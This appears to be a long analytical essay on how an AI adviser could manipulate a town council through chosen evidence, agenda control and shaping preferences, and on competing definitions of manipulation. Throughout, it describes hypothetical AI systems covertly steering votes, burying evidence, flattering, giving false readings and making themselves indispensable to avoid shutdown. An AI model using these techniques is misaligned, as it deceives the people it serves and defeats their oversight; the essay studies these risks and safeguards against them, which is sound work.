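Critics reply that unused power is everywhere. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who could still launch a secret nuclear missile at any time. It would be strange to say that the general makes everyone within range less free in their daily lives. Thomas Simpson raised a different objection, which Lovett and Pettit summarise and reply to in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Pettit's theory requires the law to protect individuals securely, and the people to control the state that makes the law. Simpson argues that a people able to control the state could also dominate each individual. Protection against an AI adviser has a similar problem, because whoever can correct or replace the adviser gains some of its power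 over the council.

Unused power can have effects too. US Steel's reputation alone kept campaigners quiet in Gary. A hidden power to steer wouldn't have this effect, because councillors can't defer to a power they don't know about.

The two views suit different purposes. If an auditor wants to know who controlled last year's sale, the servant's unused power matters little, because the members' aims determined what happened. If the council is deciding whether to keep the adviser for another ten years, that power matters a great deal, because an update could change the system's aims and the members might not notice. Even good behaviour by the adviser would not meet Pettit's standard. The council would need protection that didn't depend on the adviser's loyalty, such as another source of advice and a practical way to replace the adviser.

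## How information, options and preferences can each settle a free choice

A disloyal adviser who uses no bribes or threats can still affect what the council's members know, which options they vote on and what they want. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied these three kinds of influence separately, mostly without AI in mind. Each can let one party get its way while everyone else chooses freely.

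### Information

Kamenica (2019) uses "persuasion" for influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by changing people's incentives or making an action easier. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but he has to decide before he knows the results, and the law requires him to report them in full.

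Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge thinks each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and acquits them all. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. With the investigation that suits the prosecutor best, she convicts 60.

That investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60. That is exactly her threshold, and in the model she convicts when the two verdicts look equally good. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, so she acquits them.

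The prosecutor can't do any better. A rational judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief she started with, as they do here:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

If a judge starts out 30% sure that each defendant is guilty, and convicts a share x of them while being at least 50% sure each time, then 0.5x can't be more than 0.3, so x can't be more than 0.6. In general, if the judge starts with a belief p and convicts at a higher threshold t, the highest possible conviction rate is p ÷ t.

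The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, but she still reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

The town's adviser could use surveys in the same way. Suppose the members would sell the playing field if they thought it at least 50% likely that hardly anyone uses it, and they currently think it 30% likely. A head count on one wet Tuesday will be low if hardly anyone uses the field, but it may also be low if the field is full every weekend. The adviser can report the count and its date accurately and still have chosen that count because it favours a sale.

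The adviser benefits when some results go against it. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a prosecutor who admits that some innocent defendants are innocent but presses for the conviction of others. The judge can't tell which of his accusations are honest, so she does best to follow all of them.

To design the best investigation, the prosecutor needs to know the judge's starting belief and her threshold, but he can manage with less. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a prosecutor who doesn't know the starting belief but knows that the court has convicted 40% of the time can design evidence that guarantees at least that rate. He does better if some earlier prosecutors were fair-minded. An adviser with access to old council minutes would have a similar record to work from.

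The prosecutor also has to commit to a test with a random element, as *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) explains using the same court. A test that treated all innocent defendants alike would either clear them all, and 30% of defendants would be convicted, or incriminate them all, and the judge would ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that laws, contracts or a reputation can make such commitments believable. Software that always commissions surveys by the same procedure might do so too.

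Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other rules of communication would let the prosecutor get a rational judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. This limit doesn't apply if the judge misunderstands the investigation. If she wrongly believed that it never incriminated innocent people, the prosecutor could incriminate all 100 defendants and she would convict them all.

Adding a rival source of information may achieve nothing if that source is weak. Suppose an independent laboratory retests everyone the prosecutor accuses, never clearing a guilty person but clearing half of the innocent ones. A prosecutor who knows this in advance can choose a looser investigation that accuses 60 innocent people instead of 30. The laboratory clears 30 of them, which leaves 30 innocent and 30 guilty people, and the judge convicts 60 as before. The laboratory reduces the number of convictions he can get only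 if it clears more than four-sevenths of the innocent people he accuses. If it clears 90%, he can get at most 37. A council would therefore need a rival source that is good at catching misleading evidence, or one whose findings the adviser can't plan around.

The result depends on the prosecutor controlling the evidence, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an unexpected witness could upset his plans. It also depends on a well-defined list of possibilities with agreed probabilities. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post that applies the model to persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that nobody could define the possible states of the world in most practical cases. The 60% figure shows that informed, rational people can be steered, but it isn't an estimate of how often a real council would give in.

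### Options

A steerer who controls the options can leave everyone's beliefs alone. Suppose three members must choose between selling the field (A), leasing it to a football club (B) and leaving it as it is (C). They rank the options as follows:

- First member: A, then B, then C
- Second member: B, then C, then A
- Third member: C, then A, then B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to one of the others.

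The adviser puts two options to a vote, then puts the winner against the remaining one. The members vote sincerely, meaning they back the option they prefer in each vote without thinking ahead.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C, no change |
| B against C | B | B against A | A, sale |
| C against A | C | C against B | B, lease |

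The option that enters last wins, so the adviser can get any of the three results by choosing the order. The adviser can still do this if the members think ahead. If they know that C comes last, they can see that A would lose to it and B would beat it. The first vote is then a choice between C and B, and they choose B. The other two orders would produce A or C.

McKelvey (1976) proved a much more general result in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. It applies when options differ along at least two dimensions, such as how much of the field to build on and how much to spend on the rest, and each voter has an ideal combination and prefers whatever is closer to it. A chain of majority votes then leads from any option to any other, unless there is an option that no other option can beat, which almost never happens.

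To use this chain, an agenda-setter must know what all the voters want and be free to choose the number and order of proposals. The voters must vote sincerely and back each new proposal even if they only just prefer it. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to a much wider range of preferences, as long as they are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can even end at an option that all the voters like less than the same alternative.

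In practice the setter often has less freedom. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) found in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that when the voters' ideals come close to having a common centre, moving from a central option to an extreme one can take an impractically long series of proposals that swing back and forth. A common centre is a point that lies on every line that splits the voters evenly. The order of voting matters too. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo into the last vote, so a proposal can win only if a majority prefers it to no change. In the example, this rule would stop the sale, because two of the three members prefer to leave the field as it is, but the adviser could still get the lease.

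An agenda-setter who doesn't have to announce the proposals in advance can be more powerful. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, analysed a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote, and voters who correctly predict what the setter will do. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), includes an example with four policies. The setter ranks them W, X, Y, Z, and the status quo is Z. The three voters rank them like this:

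- First voter: Z, W, X, Y
- Second voter: X, Y, Z, W
- Third voter: Y, Z, W, X

All three voters prefer Z to W. Voting takes three rounds, and the winner of each becomes the new status quo. The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass.

The first voter likes Y least, yet she votes for it in the first round because she knows that accepting it will lead to W. If the voters reject Y, the setter will propose it again in the second round and X in the third, and both will pass. The final result would then be X, which she likes less than W. The third voter also prefers W to X, so Y gets a majority. The voters could keep Z if they could commit to rejecting every proposal, but the model doesn't allow this.

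Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition is almost certain to hold in the standard model if policies have three or more dimensions. It also holds for any issue under majority rule if the setter can attach payments to proposals, such as funds for particular members' neighbourhoods, and three rounds are then enough.

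The setter's power depends on the deadline. Other researchers have found that a setter has much less power if voters can keep reopening the matter, so a setter may gain by inventing reasons to stop. Being able to add options would also help voters. If any of the three could propose Z after W had passed, Z would win unanimously. The council's members already have that power on paper, since they may propose anything. To use it, they need to know that another option is feasible and have a chance to propose it after the adviser has finished.

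### Preferences

The last route changes what people want. In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a hungry fox sees some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they are too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) uses the fox to question the idea that society should simply satisfy people's wants. By his own account, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes. But he dislikes them only because he believed he couldn't have them, so his dislike can't justify keeping him away. Elster calls preferences formed in this way *adaptive preferences*.

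The same thing could happen to the council. Suppose the members would give a restored park 8 points out of 10 and a car park 3. The adviser wants a car park, so for a year it fills its briefings with accurate stories about drivers who couldn't find a space and never mentions restoring the park. By the end, the members would give the car park 8 and the restored park 3. They vote for the car park, and in a survey afterwards they rate the result 8. If the adviser had left their tastes alone and they had voted to restore the park, the survey would have found the same score.

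High satisfaction therefore can't show that the change was acceptable, for the same reason that 140 approvals can't distinguish a servant from a ruler. Elster describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt without limit and anything done to them satisfies them. A training process that rewarded user satisfaction regardless of its cause could give an AI system a reason to exploit this adaptation.

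People use later satisfaction as a guide, often sensibly. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding to work on her paper instead of going to the cinema because she knew she would be glad the next day. But she also imagines a drug that would distort her view of the world so that she made terrible choices and was happy with them. Being glad afterwards would be no reason to take the drug.

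Some cases are harder because the later gladness is reasonable. Harman considers parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, which would enable him to hear. They expect to love the person he becomes and to be glad of their choice, whichever way they decide. If later gladness were enough to justify a decision, they ought both to choose the implant and to refuse it.

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines the same reasoning when one person decides for another. Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old circus clown who was grateful that his father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but that didn't make breaking his son's legs acceptable. Howard argues that predicted attitudes can count only if the decision-maker compares all the relevant futures. The son would presumably also have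 been glad if his legs had been left unbroken. In the council's case, the comparison would include a future in which the members kept their old tastes and got the park, and they would be just as content in that future as in the one with the car park.

Some changes in what people want are unobjectionable. Someone who can't afford to travel might deliberately learn to enjoy local walks, which Elster would call character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain how such changes differ from objectionable ones. On his account, a preference is not independent if its real explanation must stay hidden from the person in order to explain it. The person who takes up walking knows why she did it, but the fox in the fable can't think "I find the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still sincerely find them sour.

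Telling people that their preferences were manipulated may not undo the change. Colburn borrows an example in which a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream between the frames of a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. When the audience learn about this, some may reject the craving, but others may think of good reasons to want ice cream and go on wanting it.

A record of earlier preferences gives more protection. Before the adviser starts work, the members could write down what they want for the town's land and what evidence would change their minds. Someone other than the adviser has to keep this record. If the members later care less about the field because it floods, and they had listed flooding, they have probably learned something. If nothing they listed has happened, somebody should ask what changed their minds. The record can't show which preferences are better.

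To steer people in this way, the adviser must know how their tastes respond to what they see, and must control enough of what they see for long enough. It is most likely to succeed with someone who has nobody else to talk to. Even then it could fail, since people may want something more because it is out of reach. Colburn reports that Elster's account includes counteradaptive preferences of this kind. Experiments are needed to find out how far AI systems can shift what people want.

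### When one system controls all three

The formula p ÷ t shows how the routes can work together. The members start out 30% confident that hardly anyone uses the field, and they will sell at 50%, so carefully chosen surveys can get a sale at most 60% of the time. If the adviser also controls the options and makes closing the library the only alternative to a sale, the members might be willing to sell at 40%, which raises the maximum to 75%. If a year of briefings then makes them care a little less about green space, their threshold might fall to 30%, and they would sell every time without a survey.

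Controlling two routes is enough to explain a perfect voting record. An adviser whose surveys give helpful results 60% of the time has almost no chance of winning 140 votes in a row. But if it also decides what reaches a vote, it can commission surveys for about 233 proposals, quietly drop the 93 or so with unhelpful results, and bring the other 140 to the council.

Each safeguard also becomes weaker, because it relies on information, options or preferences that the adviser now controls. The members can hire an independent surveyor only if somebody puts the idea on the agenda. They can propose a new use for the field only if they know it is affordable, and the adviser supplies the costings. They can look up what they wanted a year ago, but if their tastes have changed, they may see those earlier wishes as mistakes.

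Dividing the work would help. The council could have one body commission surveys, let residents put options on the ballot, and have the town's auditor keep the record of preferences. The council would also have to check that they weren't all consulting the same AI system.

Most real towns already have some of this protection, because councillors read newspapers, talk to their neighbours and face elections. A resident with photographs of a crowded Saturday match can give the council information that didn't come from the adviser, and a single councillor can propose leaving the field alone. Neither will achieve much if most councillors no longer want a playing field.

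## Defining manipulation by how the influence works

Honest advisers, like manipulators, shape people's information, options and preferences. Process definitions try to separate manipulation from fair influence by how the influence works, without requiring a judgment about which outcome is better, such as whether a town should have a playing field or a car park.

These definitions also leave open whether manipulation is ever justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which looks justified. Likewise, a definition can count a kind lie as manipulation without implying that telling it was wrong.

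### Four test cases

Four invented cases bring out the differences between the definitions:

- The buried petition: the council's adviser, which is trying to get the field sold, again leaves the 900 residents' petition to the last appendix of a truthful briefing, which now opens with the cost of drainage.
- The open flattery: the adviser tells a councillor that someone with her sharp mind will surely see the case for selling. She knows that it is flattering her and why, and enjoys it anyway.
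- The lung photograph: a health assistant shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung beside an accurate figure for his risk, and makes it clear that the aim is to get him to quit.
- The false reading: the assistant tells a patient who keeps skipping his tablets that his blood pressure is dangerously high, when it is only slightly raised. He starts taking them and avoids a stroke.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

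One popular idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means changing behaviour without involving deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of the four cases qualifies, because everyone in them thinks before acting. A looser version counts any non-rational influence on someone's thinking as manipulation. That includes the flattery, but it also includes the lung photograph, if the smoker already knew the figure, and a smart suit at a job interview.

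Some philosophers ask instead whether the influence makes people respond less well to the reasons they have. Massimo Renzo counts as manipulation some cases in which people do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The false reading fits this description, because the patient has a good medical reason to take his tablets but takes them because of the number he heard.

A second family of definitions treats manipulation as trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something less relevant to the choice. The false reading is plainly trickery. The buried petition is too, if 900 objections matter more to the decision than the drains do. The lung photograph is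 not, as long as the smoker's fear is in proportion to his risk. The flattery is harder to classify on this account, because the councillor isn't fooled.

Some defenders of the trickery account count an influence as manipulative if the influencer thinks the resulting belief is faulty, while others do so if the belief really is faulty. An adviser that unknowingly relies on an inaccurate database would be manipulative on the second view but not on the first.

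Treating manipulation as pressure explains cases that involve no trick. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug and could refuse it, but takes it because his doctor would obviously be upset and refusing would be awkward. The flattery works the same way if the councillor votes to sell because she doesn't want to disappoint an admirer.

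Few philosophers think that all manipulation is pressure. Defining it as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle has more recently argued that both induce mistakes, because pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Cohen doubts that any list of conditions can define manipulation, and thinks influences just resemble clear cases of it more or less closely.

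The fact that something has to come last doesn't justify burying the petition, though people sometimes defend it that way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analogy, passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence". The target must be unaware of how the influence works and unable to become aware of it easily. The flattery and the lung photograph are open, so neither counts as manipulation. The false reading does, unless the patient has a monitor at home to check it.

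Whether the council finds a petition buried in the last appendix depends on how busy its members are. Members with a free afternoon could easily find it, but members with 15 minutes for each item probably couldn't. The same briefing might therefore manipulate one council and not another. I think this describes the harm correctly, but it makes it hard for an engineer to check briefings in advance.

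A more serious problem is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure usually hide nothing. Some philosophers respond that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding that either.

Manipulation does seem to work better when it is hidden. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. The interface also explained how the tactics and incentives could harm users, so awareness alone may not account for the whole difference. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) sensibly treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

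### Influence that disregards reasons

Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. On his account, a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the target to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. Someone can therefore manipulate through carelessness, without intending to deceive.

Klenk's condition suits software that learns by trial and error. Suppose an adviser tries ten styles of briefing and keeps whichever one sells the most land. That style might happen to be honest and clear, but the condition still seems to apply, because the selection did not depend on whether the briefing showed members anything relevant. The buried petition, the flattery and the false reading count as manipulation for the same reason.

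The lung photograph is fair if the designers chose it because it shows what smoking does, but manipulative if they would have used a photograph of a spider had that tested better. An auditor can't tell which from the photograph alone, and would have to find out how the designers or the software selected it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, were interested in systems that manipulate people although their designers never meant them to. They describe four features that a definition could use:

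- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it is reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence is bad for the person.

They don't settle on one combination of criteria. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and it isn't necessary, because an untrained system could produce manipulative text by chance. A definition that left out intent would include behaviour that a system tried once while exploring. They think covertness is probably necessary, because people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it are being persuaded rather than manipulated.

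Including harm in the definition of manipulation means looking beyond how the influence works. On one account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Somebody then has to decide what "better off" means and what to compare her with. Comparing her with her earlier self would make every change suspect, including learning from the news. Comparing her with how she would be without the system means guessing how her views would have changed anyway and deciding whether that would have been good.

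Other researchers avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. But a program that arranges maths exercises so that pupils learn faster would then be manipulative, even though it has to influence them to be useful.

The main definitions give these answers:

| Definition | Buried petition | Open flattery | Lung photograph | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
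| Trickery | Yes, if it distorts attention | Usually not | No, if the fear fits the risk | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Yes, if refusing feels costly | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if hard to notice | No | No | Yes, if hard to check |
| Disregard for reasons | Yes | Yes | Depends why the designers chose it | Yes |
| All four features from Carroll and colleagues | Yes, if the sale harms the members | No | No | No, if harm means being worse off overall |

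Defining manipulation as trickery probably comes closest to ordinary judgement. But it requires deciding how much attention a petition deserves, which is close to the question that process definitions were supposed to avoid.

### Intent and deception in causal terms

An auditor can't trust software's own account of what it meant to do, so several researchers have defined intent by causes and effects. Carroll and colleagues report Hal Ashton's basic definition, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result happens, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from the result.

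The adviser that buried the petition meets all four conditions. It could have used another order, it sees the votes, it predicts that members will stop reading before the appendix, and a sale raises its score. An adviser that sorts appendices alphabetically makes no such prediction, so it doesn't intend the sale even if the petition ends up last.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition roughly requires that the system performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better option by its own estimates. Applying either definition requires knowing what the system predicts and values, which is hard to extract from a language model.

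An experiment might avoid this problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain its influence over someone. The council could require every petition to go on page one and watch what the adviser does next. If it starts describing petitioners as a noisy minority only when they oppose a sale, carelessness probably wasn't the only reason it had put petitions in appendices.

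Deception has a more settled definition, in which the deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. The false reading fits this definition if the assistant has the correct figure. True statements can also mislead, as when someone who wants you to miss a flight tells you about real plane crashes. The buried petition may not be deception, since members who never reach the appendix might form no belief about what residents think.

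### Protecting the decision to stop a system

Carey and Everitt (2023) address a narrower problem in *Human Control*, using the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The user is in control only if the chatbot obeys an instruction to stop and doesn't inappropriately influence her decision to give one.

They replace the vague second condition with *vigilance*. A person is vigilant if she orders a stop whenever carrying on would be worse for her on average, given the information she has and what the system will actually do:

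E[U | information] < E[U if stopped | information] ⇒ she orders a stop

U measures how well things go for her. The system must ensure her vigilance and obey her. It must also be "cautious", meaning that shutting it down won't leave her below a neutral baseline on average. Otherwise, it could avoid a shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions leaves her no worse off than the baseline on average. They also prove that obedience and vigilance keep the system at least as good for her as a shutdown, even if her values change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

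This is a strong guarantee about stopping, but it permits considerable manipulation. The system may still influence her mood and preferences if it does enough good at the same time. In one of the paper's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The flattery and the false reading could both be permitted on the same basis.

Even the prosecutor who won 60 convictions out of 100 could meet the condition. The judge is vigilant, because she convicts only when the evidence in front of her makes a conviction at least as good as an acquittal. The condition protects her from doing worse than she would by stopping, but it doesn't entitle her to a better investigation.

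This definition is also not purely about process, because it depends on U, the person's true values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge the difficulty. If engineers knew U, they could build a system to maximise it, and the system would hardly need instructions.

### An adviser that doesn't aim at what people want

Another approach is to remove the motive for manipulation by having the AI give people relevant information without optimising for what they end up wanting. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examines this idea in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) and thinks it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well.

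A simplified example shows how engineers might do it. Suppose the adviser scores 10 points only if the council sells the field. A slanted briefing gives a 0.9 chance of a sale and a balanced one gives 0.4, so their expected scores are 9 and 4, and the adviser slants the briefing. The engineers then change the calculation to use 0.4 as the chance of a sale, whatever the briefing contains. Both briefings now have an expected score of 4. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of design as hiding the incentive, because the system optimises as if its output had no effect on the person.

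The adviser then has no reason to bury petitions, flatter councillors or invent readings to change what people want. But it also has no reason to use the lung photograph, whose only purpose is to make the smoker want to quit. An exception for influence that people have asked for would help, since someone can meaningfully agree to be influenced, for instance by asking a recommendation system to get them to study more maths.

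A blank page also scores 4, which is a bigger problem. Carey and Everitt find the same weakness in a related method, causal indifference. This method stops a system from trying to influence an instruction but gives it no incentive to inform the person properly.

Byrnes turns this into an objection about teaching. He expects the most important use of very advanced AI to be working out important truths, including about AI safety, and explaining them to people. He studies AIs that would learn somewhat as brains do, and he doesn't think such an AI could explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. A good teacher notices that a pupil is confused, tries another example and checks again. The teacher is optimising the pupil's beliefs, and new beliefs change what people want. A councillor who understands that the playing field keeps floodwater out of 200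 houses will probably stop wanting to build on it.

The most promising of several replies from readers of the post is that the AI should aim for understanding rather than a particular conclusion. The adviser would keep explaining the evidence and arguments until the council members grasped them, and would then be indifferent to how they voted. Politics teachers mark essays in a similar way, on understanding rather than on the side the student takes. The council could test its members' understanding with a quiz that included the case against selling. But an adviser could teach the members everything about drainage and leave out the residents. It has to aim for an understanding of whatever is relevant, and somebody has to decide what is relevant.

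Another reply would allow the adviser only limited, short-sighted influence. When asked about drainage, it would explain drainage as clearly as it could, without considering how the answer might affect a vote next year. If it saw a danger further ahead, it could argue the point openly, but not adjust the tone of the briefing to address it. This would rule out a year-long campaign for a car park. It would also lose some useful foresight, though perhaps not much if the adviser may state its concerns.

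A third reader suggested checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. The adviser is manipulating people if every conversation ends in a sale, and counselling them if councillors who care about income reach a different conclusion from those who care about green space. This resembles changing the members' aims in the two-way test. The check works better for choices than for facts, since every pupil of a good arithmetic teacher should reach the same answers.

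Max Harms had earlier proposed a cruder rule, which penalises an AI for moving people's values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the rule should protect only basic values. Under this version, an AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes her plans, but shouldn't tell her harrowing stories about pigs to make her care more about them. The rule would protect the councillors' love of green space, but it wouldn't stop the adviser from burying the petition, because a missing fact can change a plan without changing anyone's values.

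Byrnes doubts that any exact definition will be useful for building safe AI. He argues that the better a system can predict people, the less sense it makes to talk about leaving them to decide. An adviser that could foresee the vote after every possible briefing would still have to send one of those briefings. I don't think this defeats the proposal, because the adviser can foresee the result of a briefing without choosing the briefing to get that result. A doctor may know that an honest explanation will lead a patient to refuse surgery and still give that explanation.

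### Definitions that researchers now use

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a process definition, in which manipulation influences people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Unlike Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the definition doesn't require significant harm.

The false reading is therefore manipulation even though the patient benefits. The buried petition is also manipulation if the adviser uses the order to bypass the members' reasoning. Manipulation doesn't require secrecy, so the flattery could count if it works through a bias. The definition would permit the lung photograph if it helps the smoker understand the risk accurately, but the wording leaves open whether fear helps or hinders him.

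To apply the definition, the researchers count how often a model uses manipulative cues, which they can do before its release. They separately measure changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, which they call "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments may have caused some of the change. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models, but Akbulut and colleagues say the standards for evaluating manipulation are still "nascent".

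Academic groups define manipulation differently. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. The false reading might not meet this definition, because the patient knows that the assistant wants him to take his tablets. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, look for hidden influence, exploited vulnerabilities and personal targeting, without requiring all of them. They judge separately whether the manipulation is wrong, considering who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether the decision can be reversed. They can therefore classify a chatbot that secretly promotes healthy habits as manipulative and still approve of it.

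*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also defines manipulation as covert. But its benchmark scores conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, two of which are forms of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise. A chatbot that flattered everyone openly could therefore score poorly without meeting the paper's definition of manipulation.

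## The argument that manipulation cannot be defined without human interests

Process definitions kept requiring a judgment about what matters. Somebody had to decide how important the petition was before they could say whether the adviser had buried it or merely put it last. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on making oracles safe, argues that nobody can separate manipulation from explanation without judging what the influence does for the listener.

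### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong first argues that an AI has a reason to influence people's actions if it needs them to do something, and their feelings if its goal includes those feelings. This applies to friendly systems too, since their goals would include people's happiness. Unless designers can make a system indifferent to what people do and feel, they need a rule that forbids manipulation but permits explanation.

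Suppose the town's adviser has two pages to explain a 400-page flood study. An honest adviser would simplify the hydrology, leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stress whatever helps the members follow, and play down what would only confuse them. A clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring the truth doesn't separate the two, because a manipulator can choose which true statements to make. Requiring the whole truth doesn't either, because the adviser still has to choose how to order the 400 pages.

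Armstrong concludes that the only difference left is whether the members end up understanding the matter better. That is a judgement about the result, whereas people usually think of manipulation as a fault in the method. He adds that engineers who reward a system for improving people's understanding are rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, and so for manipulation.

The two briefings may look the same, but the advisers had different reasons for leaving facts out. The honest adviser thought the facts shouldn't affect the decision, while the manipulator expected that they would. An auditor could give the members the omitted facts and see whether they change their minds. But a 400-page study contains many facts that might sway somebody, such as a heron's nest beside the drain. To decide whether leaving out the nest misled anyone, the auditor has to know what the members care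 about. The test therefore depends on human interests, although so far only on what the members say they want for the town.

The last step of the argument is too strong, since teachers also aim for a particular state of mind in their pupils. A practical worry remains, because understanding is hard to measure and a system might learn to produce good measurements instead.

### The valet and the billionaire

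People's stated aims can be a poor guide. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong compares "corrigible" AI, which helps its users and keeps them in control, to a valet. An ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting that grandnephew's best pictures on top. A representative selection would be fairer, and asking the billionaire how he wants to judge his grandnephews would be better still.

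The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or what to do if only a manipulative conversation would get him to admit the truth. If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet also has to choose whether to serve the present man, the man he used to be, or the man he wrongly remembers being.

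The problem gets worse if he wants to give the money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good. The valet could teach him to look at administrative costs, move him with stories of suffering, or remind him of his own community. Each approach fits his present values, and each would leave him with different values.

Armstrong accepts that some methods, such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, are plainly wrong, and that an AI could learn from examples to avoid them. He doubts this would help against a system that could convince anyone of anything in a "gentle and enjoyable one hour conversation". Designers would have to compare what the person ended up believing, valuing and doing with some ideal version of that outcome, which would require knowing a great deal about the person's true values.

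Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose ideas *The limits of corrigibility* criticises, replied that users can ask an AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to change their values, they can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it has to keep lying, and further questions may expose the lies. This is a good defence against a system that is bad at lying, but Armstrong answered that truthful replies can mislead too. The valet, for example, could say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

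Another reader described an AI that has no hidden aim and openly offers to go through the arguments about a moral question, but gives some kinds of argument too much weight. The user could question it at length, get honest answers and still adopt a mistaken view. That seems more like an error than manipulation, but it would change the user's values anyway.

### Byrnes and free will

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the ordinary concept of manipulation rests on an incoherent picture of decisions. In his view, people picture a decision as starting in the chooser's free will, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, and call it manipulation. But Ahmed's decisions always have earlier causes, including his biology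 and circumstances.

Byrnes expects an AI to outgrow that picture as it gets better at predicting people. He compares this to balancing a pile of rocks without asking whether the rocks are deciding for themselves. He also thinks that "counsel" and "manipulation" are partly approving and disapproving names for the same thing. An AI that wanted to follow social norms, but also wanted as many paperclips as possible, might gradually shift the norms towards paperclips and call its influence counsel. Its desire not to manipulate people would be "no constraint at all".

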